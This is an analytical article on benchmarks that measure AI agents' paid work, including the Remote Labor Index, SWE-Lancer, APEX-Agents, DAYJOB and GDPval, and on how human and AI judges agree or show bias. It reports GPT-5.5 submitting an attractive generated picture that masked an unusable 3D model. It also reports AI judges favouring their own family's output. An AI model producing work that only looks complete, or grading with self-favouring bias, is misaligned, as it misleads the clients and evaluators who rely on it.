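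Another client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voiceover. The agent has to invent every scene, draw it in a consistent style and match it to the speech. Newer models produce smoother animation and synchronize it better with the voice, but even Fable 5's video falls short of a professional's.

The floor-plan project shows how much work an AI can have to do to earn a single pass. The client supplies a scanned plan of an apartment, photographs and measurements, and asks for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic pictures and a 3D file. The client also wants six furniture layouts for the apartment and separate drawings for the lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation. A freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project. An AI could do most of it well and still fail because one of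 the drawings was unusable.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture might well have paid, and would have discovered the problem when a builder opened the model. The "reasonable client" in the instructions is therefore more careful than some real clients. Checking this carefully takes skill with the software, which is one reason an automated judge passed far too much of GPT-5.5's work.

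The automation rate counts all of these failures equally, as zero, because the index measures what an AI can sell without a person finishing the work. A jewellery designer might be able to fix Fable 5's prongs in an hour, in which case the AI has done most of a job that someone would pay for. GPT-5.5's bathroom model would have to be rebuilt from scratch. If the purchase test allowed an hour of human repairs, the scores would be higher, perhaps by a lot.

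### Longer projects were not harder

Researchers often describe an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Models did best on GDPval's shortest tasks, which fits that pattern. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length.

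According to the Remote Labor Index, the hours a person needs are a poor measure of how hard a project is for AI when the work is this varied. A trained musician can transcribe a tune fairly quickly, and a person can play-test a fast-moving game just by playing it, but current models can do neither. Digital art and code can take a person many hours and a model only minutes.

This would also explain the difference from GDPval, where most deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and slides. Among jobs of the same type, a longer one usually has more parts that can go wrong. In the index, the type of work varies along with the length. If many short projects were music transcriptions and many long ones were web pages, the overall success rate could stay flat even though longer web pages were harder than shorter ones. Testing this would require comparing long and short projects within each category,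 but 38 successes across 23 categories are too few for that.

The data are not really enough to establish the flat pattern either. The freelancers gave completion times for 84% of the projects, or about 200. If Fable 5 had completed 20% of the shorter half and 12% of the longer half, that difference could still be chance, so the data don't rule out a moderate decline in completion rate on longer projects. They do make a steep decline unlikely, especially as the researchers saw no decline for any of the models they compared.

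How long a human developer would take is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI could make something like Cotra's visual novel. Models can do work like the code and the individual pictures in minutes. But keeping a character recognisable through two hours of scenes is similar to keeping a house consistent from one view to the next, which agents in 2025 often failed to do in projects with only a handful of pictures.

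## Benchmarks that price each job and check it with tests or rubrics

The Remote Labor Index needs three people to look at every deliverable. Other benchmarks also record the price of a job, or at least an estimate of the hours it takes, but use a computer program or an AI model to check whether the work is good enough. This makes it much cheaper to test a new model, but nobody judges the work as a client would.

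### SWE-Lancer

Samuel Miserendino and others at OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. It contains about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. In the coding tasks, the AI has to write the fix or feature itself. The Decoder reports that prices run from $50 for a simple bug fix to $32,000 for a complex feature. One $1,000 job was to fix avatars that looked different from page to page.

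Experienced developers wrote end-to-end tests for these jobs. The tests operate the finished software as a user would. The avatar test, for example, logs in, uploads profile pictures and moves between accounts. An AI gets the full price if its code passes and nothing if it fails.

In the management tasks, the AI reads several developers' proposals and picks one, and it scores if the real manager chose the same one. The manager had a budget, so that choice was something like a purchase, but the AI is only predicting it and can succeed by luck. A random guess among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, whereas guessing is unlikely to fix an avatar bug.

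The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks. On the public part of the benchmark, it was credited with $208,050 out of a possible $500,800.

Coding scores have risen a lot since then, though OpenAI has changed both the jobs and the units. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) revised the benchmark to fix several problems that had affected the dollar totals. The new version also runs offline, since internet access had been a main reason scores varied. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported scores on the public coding jobs of $112,000 for GPT-5, $86,000 for o3 and $34,000 for GPT-4.1. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) instead reported percentages, 74.6% for GPT-5.2 and 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not say whether these are shares of the jobs or of the money.

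Those appear to be the last SWE-Lancer scores in OpenAI's launch announcements. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 soon afterwards, it left the benchmark out of its coding results without giving a reason.

OpenAI did explain why it had dropped SWE-bench Verified, another test-based coding benchmark. It found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, partly because they had learned details that the tests required but the instructions left out. *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量頂尖編碼能力* (2026), the Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement, describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4% of the audited problems, the tests rejected working code. These problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might score no more than about 84%. The best AI score had reached 80.9%.

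SWE-Lancer may have similar problems. Its end-to-end tests should depend less on exactly how the code is written, but half of the jobs by value have been public since February 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

### Why "dollars earned" is not income

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $208,050 in earnings is hypothetical. Clients had already hired freelancers for these jobs, and the AI redid them from a complete description of each one. A freelancer also has to find the job, win it over other bidders, ask about anything unclear and make changes afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed three out of four coding jobs, and a freelancer with that record would soon have trouble getting hired.

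The totals also count the same money more than once. If ten models pass the $1,000 avatar job, each is credited with $1,000, but the client would have paid only once. "Dollars earned" is therefore better understood as a score weighted by price than as a revenue forecast.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025), an imitation of SWE-Lancer, shows how little a benchmark's dollar figures can mean. Noever and McKee turned job advertisements from Freelancer.com into 1,115 small programming exercises with automatic tests. An advertisement for data entry might become a request for a short script that processes a spreadsheet. They predicted each job's price with a statistical model, using tags such as "machine learning". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, "earned" $1.52 million of about $1.6 million.

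The exercises are much easier than the advertised jobs but keep prices based on those jobs. The total also seems inconsistent with the reported average of $306 per task, which would put 1,115 tasks at about $341,000. Noever and McKee acknowledge that their tasks leave out the ambiguity and context of real freelance projects.

### How a few expensive jobs can change the ranking

Even with real prices, the total can depend on very few jobs. Suppose a benchmark has ten jobs, priced at $50, $50, $100, $100, $150, $200, $250, $500, $1,600 and $7,000, which add up to $10,000. Agent A passes the eight cheapest. Agent B passes only the $7,000 job, the $200 job and one of the $50 jobs.

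| | Jobs passed | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 of 10 | $1,400 |
| Agent B | 3 of 10 | $7,250 |

A completed far more jobs, but B's jobs were worth far more in total. If the test for the $7,000 job had wrongly passed code that didn't work, B would have only two jobs and $250, and A would lead on both measures.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of jobs:

effective number = (sum of the prices)² / (sum of the squared prices)

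If all ten jobs cost the same, the answer is ten. For these prices, it is 100,000,000 / 51,960,000, or about 1.9. So if an agent is equally likely to pass each job, luck affects its share of the dollars about as much as it would affect the share of jobs passed in a two-job test. SWE-Lancer has far more jobs and is less extreme, but its $32,000 feature still counts as much as 640 bug fixes at $50 each.

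Both rankings are valid. The count is better for estimating how many of its small requests a company could give to an AI, while the dollar total is better for estimating how much of a freelance budget is at stake. A buyer would want a benchmark to report both.

### Prices based on experts' time

Most professional work has no public price, unlike jobs on Upwork. *$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 tasks in law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science. Each of its tasks is priced at the number of hours a senior expert would need multiplied by the market wage, according to *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026). If the prices total the million dollars in the benchmark's name, the average task is worth $2,500, compared with about $700 for SWE-Lancer.

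The AI has to find authoritative sources, decide between conflicting evidence and apply the rules of the field. Its answer is scored against a rubric for factual accuracy, logic, practicality and professional standards. This has a clear advantage over asking a client, because legal and medical advice are credence goods, meaning buyers can't easily judge their quality even after buying them. A client may happily pay for advice based on a repealed law, but an expert who writes a rubric can include a check for that error.

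The price is less convincing, because it rises with the time experts think a job would take, whether or not anyone would pay for that time. Those estimates can also be wrong. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had new experts do 96 professional tasks from scratch. The work took 1.37 hours on average, but the estimates averaged 1.70, about 24% too high. (The paper gives 33%, which seems to be based on the average estimate for the whole benchmark.) If the hours in $OneMillion-Bench were overestimated by the same proportion, its total price would fall from $1 million to about $806,000.

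Time is also a poor guide to price when the workers come from different markets. Brand and Burnham note that two hours with an experienced corporate lawyer could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which took a freelancer 29 hours.

### APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

APEX-Agents reports hours but doesn't convert them into dollars. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, built the benchmark from 33 simulated projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. For each project, a team of professionals spent five to ten days playing roles such as partner and analyst, while another expert played the customer. They sent emails, did research and produced reports and spreadsheets, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Some files are irrelevant to the task, so the AI has to work out which ones matter.

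The experts then wrote 480 tasks that use these files. In one, the AI must give a company's price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places. Only 58 tasks require the AI to create or edit a file, and the rest require a written answer. Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, about four on average, and an AI model checks the work against each criterion separately. The work passes only if it meets them all.

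When the benchmark launched in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. Brand and Burnham report a score of 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), published in August, reports 34.4% for a single agent and 38.5% for a team of agents. Stronger models may well have scored higher. As *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out, the public leaderboard lets models reason as long as they can and uses the newest tools, so results from other set-ups are not directly comparable.

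The task writers could try their tasks on leading models and then make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. But it does make the score a poor estimate of the share of a banker's tasks that AI can do, because the writers were less likely to keep a task unchanged if the models could do it easily.

Vidgen and colleagues also ran every model eight times on every task, which helps to show whether asking again after a failure is worthwhile, a question GDPval left open. If Gemini 3 Flash had an independent 24% chance of passing on each attempt, it would have passed about 89% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. It passed only 36.7% at least once, including 13.4% that it passed all eight times, and never passed the other 63.3%. A client whose task is among that 63.3% gains almost nothing by asking again, so calculations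 that treat attempts as independent are much too optimistic, at least for this kind of work.

*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), covers a much wider range of work. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though 323 were still awaiting final checks. More than 250 experts contributed, many by submitting past projects that had taken days or weeks. The AI uses ordinary professional software on a virtual computer, and a program compares its files with the expert's or checks them against a rubric. The researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

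The strongest set-up tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. The average across set-ups on the hardest tasks was below 1%. Newer models would presumably do better, but GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval. Both benchmarks are presented as measures of economically valuable work, so a statement that AI can do most such work, or almost none of it, means little without the name of the benchmark.

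### Should economic value decide which tasks to test?

Li and colleagues criticize all of these benchmarks for choosing tasks by wages or GDP, which they think treats AI as a replacement for workers. They think researchers should ask what workers want help with instead. They built JobBench from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their job.

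For reporters, one such duty is checking facts against source material. In a GDPval task, the AI edits a story using sources someone has already collected. In the JobBench version, the AI has to compare several years of water-quality data with government guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities most at risk and assemble the material for an article.

JobBench has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set, and an average of 35.6 criteria per task. The criteria are linked in chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and the AI gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct conclusion based on the wrong data gets no credit. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder set, at 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 42.7%. These scores are average shares of the available credit, not the percentage of tasks finished.

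The objection is fair if the aim is to decide what developers should build. Workers know which duties are tedious, and a benchmark made of those duties gives developers a reason to automate them first. The objection is weaker against the purchase test, which measures whether AI can do the work, not whether anyone wants it to. A reporter might love to hand over fact-checking but hate to hand over writing, even though newspapers buy writing and wouldn't buy fact-checking separately.

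JobBench also relies partly on economic value. Li and colleagues selected the occupations whose workers most wanted automation, then ranked them by total wages. They kept a task only if the AI systems they tried collectively met more than 90% of its rubric over repeated attempts. This helps show that the rubrics are achievable, but it removes tasks that no current AI can do, which are among the most informative for measuring capability.

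### Longer jobs and mistakes that carry forward

Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) made the tasks in *DAYJOB* longer and told the AI less about them. A professional would need an estimated 13.6 hours on average for each of the 50 healthcare tasks and 16.6 hours for each of the 80 finance tasks. The healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, and the finance requests average 81 words and come with about 26, compared with 337 words and one file in GDPval's public tasks. The AI has to find out for itself what the job involves, including problems that the person asking doesn't know about.

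In one task, a colleague wants to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund and asks whether anything should stop them going out. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. An AI that misses this can still write a tidy memo in which every later figure agrees with the wrong one. Finley and colleagues found agents making this kind of mistake elsewhere too, accepting claims that the files contradicted and carrying wrong numbers through otherwise consistent analyses.

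The rubrics have a median of about 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one. This is a very strict rule. If an agent had a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, and the chances were independent, it would pass only 22% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much depends on the pass mark:

| Criteria an attempt must meet | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
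| All | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All but one | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

A client's own standard probably lies somewhere in this range, but it can't be expressed as a single percentage because some criteria matter far more than others. In the fund task, an agent can find the $26 million mistake and still fail because it says the reports can go out once someone confirms which currency unit the price is in, even though many managers would be happy with that memo. But under a 95% rule, an agent could pass after missing the most important point. Finley and colleagues use the strict rule for their main score because of this problem.

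Even so, scores are rising quickly. The earlier Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of healthcare attempts, about a third of Opus 5.5's rate, and 11.3% of finance attempts, about half of Opus 5.5's rate.

For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11 real projects that had originally taken weeks or months, including a company refinancing and an interior design, and divided them into 150 linked subtasks. Each subtask starts from the files the AI made earlier, including any mistakes. New documents and client feedback arrive during the project, some of it from simulated clients who respond to what the AI has sent them. If a client corrects a payment amount, the AI has to mention the correction in a note and also update the payment schedule that later calculations use.

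Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the final package, with 65.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.7. All seven systems scored between 11.3 and 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the separate subtasks. In one final package, the closing memo and the task list contradicted each other about what was holding up the project. Another still listed a design decision as current after it had been replaced.

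Mistakes that carry forward may explain only part of the gap, because the two scores come from different rubrics. The rubric for the final package also checks whether the files agree with each other and whether a client could accept the whole set, and those requirements may be harder to meet. Starting some runs from an expert's files and others from the AI's own would help separate the two explanations. With only 11 projects, the exact size of the gap is also uncertain. Still, a client who commissions a refinancing needs a complete package whose files agree, and a benchmark made of separate tasks can't show whether an AI would deliver one.

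### What tests and rubrics catch and miss

Automatic checks are attractive mainly because researchers can repeat them cheaply. Vidgen and colleagues had 30,720 attempts to mark, which would have taken human experts nearly 56,000 hours at 109 minutes each, the time GDPval's judges took. Li and colleagues can mark a full run of JobBench for about $2. Every model also has to meet the same written requirements, although an AI marker can apply them wrongly.

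Tests and rubrics are good at catching faults that a client would overlook. Almost nobody reading a well-formatted fund report would notice that one price was in cents, but a rubric can include a criterion that identifies the holding and the size of the error. People can only write criteria for faults they know about, though, and the experts who write rubrics concentrate on the substance of the work. APEX-Agents includes only criteria that are essential to completing the task, so a consultant's report could meet all of them and still be so badly organised that the client rejects it. In SWE-Lancer, a new feature could pass every test even if its buttons had clashing colours and the next developer couldn't understand its code.

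This hardly matters for a price-to-earnings ratio, which is either right or wrong. It matters much more for an advertisement or a piece of jewellery, which is why the Remote Labor Index abandoned rubrics. A more complete test would use a rubric to catch errors a client can't see and a person in the client's role to judge everything else.

Automatic checks also limit which jobs a benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters," for example, because it has no objective target to check. They would accept a task to reproduce a particular existing game, since a program can compare the two versions' maps, characters and events. Under that rule, Cotra's visual novel could appear in the benchmark only if the AI had to copy an existing one.

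## How far judges agree and what sways them

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the rubric benchmarks all depend on a person or an AI model deciding whether a piece of work is good enough. Qualified judges often disagree about the same work, and even when they agree they may share a bias, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that a score is right.

### How often GDPval's experts agree

Judges can prefer the AI's deliverable, prefer the human's, or call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues score the agreement between two judges as 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they prefer opposite deliverables, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. By this measure, agreement averages 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and OpenAI's automated grader, which is built on GPT-5.

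Judges who guessed would also agree fairly often. Suppose the AI wins 35% of comparisons, ties 12% and loses 53%, and two judges give verdicts at random in those proportions. They choose opposite sides 37.1% of the time, and exactly one of them calls a tie 21.1% of the time. The average distance between their numbers is therefore 0.371 + 0.5 × 0.211, or about 0.48, which means they agree about 52% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes this part:

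corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing would produce a result of 0, and perfect agreement would produce 1. With these shares, the experts' 70.8% becomes about 0.39 and the automated grader's 65.7% becomes about 0.28. The gap of five percentage points is more than a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

Patwardhan and colleagues decided against standard corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa because their verdicts have an order, with a tie between a win and a loss. This is a fair objection to the simplest kappa, which treats a win and a tie as just as far apart as a win and a loss. But weighted kappa gives partial credit for verdicts that are close. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, uses it on a three-point scale. The calculation above is also a weighted kappa, so OpenAI could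 have reported one.

The 0.39 is only illustrative, because the 70.8% pools models with very different win rates. Patwardhan and colleagues found that judges agreed most about the weakest models, and explain that these models' work is easy to tell from a professional's. Chance also raises agreement. If a model wins 10% of its comparisons, ties 4% and loses 86%, judges who guessed at those rates would agree 79% of the time. Allowing for this would probably bring the corrected figure below 0.39.

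Disagreement also affects the scores. If every comparison had a right answer and judges made independent mistakes at a fixed rate, agreement of 70.8% would mean that each judge was right about 82% of the time. An AI whose work was worse on every task would still win about 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won or tied only 13.7%, so experts must make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In close contests, random mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, which raises it for a model somewhat worse than the professionals and lowers it for one somewhat better.

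Two judges can disagree without either being wrong. Two restaurant owners, for example, may want different menus, and each can be right about what they would buy. In a purchase test, a 60–40 split among judges can therefore reflect the share of buyers who would pay.

### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time when judging whether AI work was as good as the freelancer's. That is much higher than the agreement among GDPval's experts, but AI failed almost all of these projects, so high agreement was likely even by chance. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, the best rate at launch, they would agree about 95.1% of the time, nearly always by rejecting the work.

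The evaluators probably did better than guessing. Agreement of 94.4% means 56 disagreements in 1,000 pairs of verdicts. If these were all about whether to accept the work, each contains one acceptance, so at least 56 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 2.8%, were acceptances. If both evaluators also accepted the work in 25 pairs, about as many as a 2.5% automation rate allows, the corrected agreement would be 0.44, slightly higher than GDPval's. But when one evaluator accepted a deliverable, a second would have agreed less than half the time.

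According to the paper's appendix, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators judge a random subset of projects and revised the instructions until agreement reached at least 85%. The final version produced 94.4% agreement. This is good evidence that evaluators can recognise the obvious failures that made up most of the work in 2025, but there were too few successes to tell how reliably they recognise success.

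The launch scores therefore depend more on the researchers' own checks, which found no wrongly rejected work in 50 comparisons. With a sample of that size, the share of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%. In that case, the true automation rate at launch would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. AI would still have failed most projects, but the later rise to 15.8% would look much less steep.

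Evaluators agreed less when they compared two AI deliverables for Elo ratings. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and opposite answers 5.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them called a tie. Agreement on GDPval's measure is therefore 75.5%, or about 0.45 after correcting for chance if the three answers were equally common. So when the result is not obvious in advance, the index's evaluators seem to agree about as well as GDPval's experts.

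High raw agreement can still be meaningful when one answer dominates. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts checked an AI judge's scores and explanations. They agreed on 96.19% of the scores, and agreement was 0.79 after correction for chance. They agreed on the explanations 66% of the time, but the corrected figure was only 0.12.

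As AI improves, 94.4% agreement would become more impressive because evaluators would agree less often by chance. At Claude Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8%, evaluators who guessed would agree only 73% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would correspond to 0.79 after correcting for chance. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and the July 2026 announcement of Fable 5's score doesn't include a new agreement figure.

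### An automated judge that passed too much work

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to replace it. The agent opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted a single threshold until the agent's acceptance rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. It then tested the agent on two newer models.

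| Work judged | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the percentages cover all 240 projects, the automated judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people passed 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 deliverables that the judge passed.

The Center's explanation is that the judge and the agents it evaluates lack the same skills. To evaluate a 3D model properly, a judge has to operate the design software, which current agents do badly. For example, it has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch the bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 faked with an image generator.

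The calibration method probably contributed too. A judge can match an overall acceptance rate of 3.3% without accepting the right 3.3%. The older work also had more faults that are easy to detect, such as missing or corrupted files. Once newer models stopped making those mistakes, a judge that relied on detecting them would have had little basis for rejecting anything.

Similarly, *BenGER* (2026) found that an AI judge could stand in for an expert on human-written answers to German legal problems, but not on AI-written ones. The comparison used a single expert, so it is weaker evidence, but it also suggests that a judge validated on one kind of work can fail on another.

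The index's automated judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center concludes that the judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but it overstated how fast the models improved. Between the older models and Opus 4.8, the acceptance rate rose about two and a half times according to people and about six times according to the judge.

An AI judge can exaggerate differences between models even without a calibration problem. *EuroExec* (2026) compares expert and AI scores for answers to difficult questions about running European businesses. Experts scored Fable 5 at 4.14 and GLM-5.2 at 3.41, while the AI judge scored them at 4.54 and 3.22. Both ranked Fable 5 higher, but the gap between the AI judge's scores was nearly twice as large.

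AI judges can be too strict as well as too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, an AI judge gave higher marks for correctness than people did. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the opposite for questions about legislation. Its judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, often for lack of detail, and accepted only 3% of those they considered incorrect. Researchers therefore have to measure the error for each judge and each kind of work, rather than apply a standard discount to AI scores.

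### AI judges and their own families

OpenAI's grader agreed less with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that prefers work from its own model family may be right that it is better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family by keeping the candidate the same and changing the judge. It used larger and smaller models from each of four open-weight families, so that no judge saw its own answers. In 9,312 judgements, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while judges from the other three families gave the same answers 54.4%. Judges from all four families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Simply comparing how each judge treated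 different candidates would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

These were older models, and newer judges may be less biased. But in OpenAI's April results, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points on GDPval, so a seven-point bias in an AI judge from OpenAI or Anthropic could have greatly enlarged that lead or reversed it.

Hiding the model's name does little to reduce bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical AI judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that concealing the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The bias seems to come from the text itself. Awuni and colleagues found that the family effect shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each judge found each answer, though they don't claim to have shown that predictability causes the effect. In its imitation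 of GDPval-AA, *WorkFactory* (2026) tells its judge never to infer a model's identity from its style. That instruction won't help much if the judge prefers familiar writing without identifying its author.

Detailed rubrics don't stop judges from favouring their own output either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, the bias changed scores by up to 10 points. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judges that read images also favour their own output, which matters for benchmarks where judges grade pictures of slides and pages.

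Not every study finds this bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own family after allowing for human scores, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among leading models. In both, judges rated answers one at a time. Pombal and colleagues found the bias to be much worse when judges chose between two answers, as they do in GDPval-AA, so the format may explain part of the difference.

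Presentation order can also bias paired comparisons. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. Random guessing would change the winner half the time, so position partly influenced these judges' choices. *RRSI* (2026), which compares AI work with GDPval's human versions, handles this by showing every pair in both orders to three judges from different developers and taking a majority vote. Artificial Analysis has also moved GDPval-AA from a single Gemini judge to a panel, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

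Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. In *Joules-to-GDP*, three AI judges from different companies agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of GDPval comparisons. The main judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%), but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%.

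Two of the benchmarks with long rubrics rely on a single AI judge. Finley and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade DAYJOB and report no comparison with human graders. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the same company as the judge, came first in both fields, leading GPT-6 Astra by 13.1 points in healthcare but only 2.4 in finance. An attempt must meet every criterion to pass, so even a slight bias in the judge could have a large effect. With 50 independent criteria, raising the chance of passing each one from 97% to 98% raises the overall pass rate from 22% to 36%. Opus 5.5's lead may be real, but it would be more convincing if people or another company's model regraded some of the attempts.

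Liu and colleagues checked DeliverBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, against experts. The judge and the experts agreed on 446 of 478 criteria, or 93.31%. Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.84 if about 70% of the criteria were met and 0.63 if 90% were met. All the work in this check came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same model family as the judge, so the result can't show whether the judge treats other companies' models equally.

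### What sways human judges

Appearance sways judges, and it may have decided which model came first in the original GDPval study. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, and experts particularly liked its formatting and slide layouts. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but lost mostly because of formatting errors. A client might reasonably reject an ugly presentation, but the comparison probably gives appearance too much weight because bad layouts are much easier to notice than wrong calculations.

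GDPval's experts also had ways to recognise AI work. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content. Its own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The experiments with author labels suggest that experts who recognised an AI's work may have marked it down. Experts who expected a particular model to be good could also have marked its work up.

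OpenAI could have rewritten all the deliverables in a common style, but that would have changed the work it wanted to test. A less intrusive option is to ask each expert, after the verdict, which deliverable they think an AI made and how sure they are. If the AI wins much more often among experts who guess wrong, recognition may be affecting the score. This comparison isn't conclusive, because poor work may also be easier to recognise as AI-made.

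Time limits make evaluators more likely to miss some faults than others. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison, which is enough time to notice an empty file but may be too little to find a misplaced wall in a convincing set of architectural drawings. Evaluators are therefore likely to overrate AI work more as it improves, unless the time limit is also raised.

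Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), art experts agreed more when they compared two paintings than when they scored each one separately. That favours comparing pieces of work, as GDPval does, over asking whether a piece is acceptable. But a comparison doesn't show whether either version is worth paying for.

Deciding whether work is acceptable can be especially difficult. *RECITE* (2026) compared an AI judge with ten experts on whether two versions of a clinical trial's eligibility criteria meant the same thing. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 when they rated on a scale from 0 to 4 and 0.29 when they gave a yes-or-no verdict, though the second estimate was very uncertain. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first gives credit for near misses. Still, a purchase is a yes-or-no decision, and many deliverables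 will be borderline.

### Experts, buyers and other judges

GDPval's judges work in the occupation they are judging, so they are closer to sellers than to buyers. An accountant reviewing a colleague's spreadsheet may care about the method, while a small shop owner mainly wants to know how much tax to pay. The accountant is more likely to notice an error that would cost the owner money, but the owner can better judge whether the explanation is clear and whether they would pay for the work.

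Experts and other judges can reach opposite conclusions, as trained writers and general readers did when Chakrabarty and colleagues had both groups compare literary excerpts. General readers buy most books, so their judgments are closer to a purchase test for fiction. Expert judgments are more useful for credence goods such as legal opinions.

Trained evaluators play the role of the index's "reasonable client", and they lose no money if they accept bad work. A real client may have a deadline, a limited budget and bad experiences with past freelancers. Researchers could test how much this matters by paying people who have recently commissioned similar projects to judge some of the same deliverables. If these people accepted twice as many as the evaluators did, the automation rate would be a poor estimate of what clients would buy, even if the evaluators agreed perfectly with each other.

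An AI judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. This can happen when individual experts have unusual preferences and the AI's verdict is closer to the average. Ten pairs are too few to establish that the AI is the better judge, but the result shows why comparing a grader with one expert at a time isn't enough.

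### What a judging protocol should report

A benchmark should publish how often both judges accept, how often both reject, and how often they disagree, rather than a single agreement percentage. Readers could then calculate agreement corrected for chance and see how often a second judge confirms an acceptance. A benchmark that uses an automated grader should publish the same breakdown comparing the grader's verdicts with people's, separately for each developer's models, and include work from the newest models.

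Agreement should be measured from the verdicts judges give before they talk to each other. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three AI models graded students' oral exams and then discussed their marks. For one group of students, complete agreement among the graders rose from 29% to 74%. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, but it may also have led the graders to adopt the same mistake, and the higher figure doesn't show which happened.

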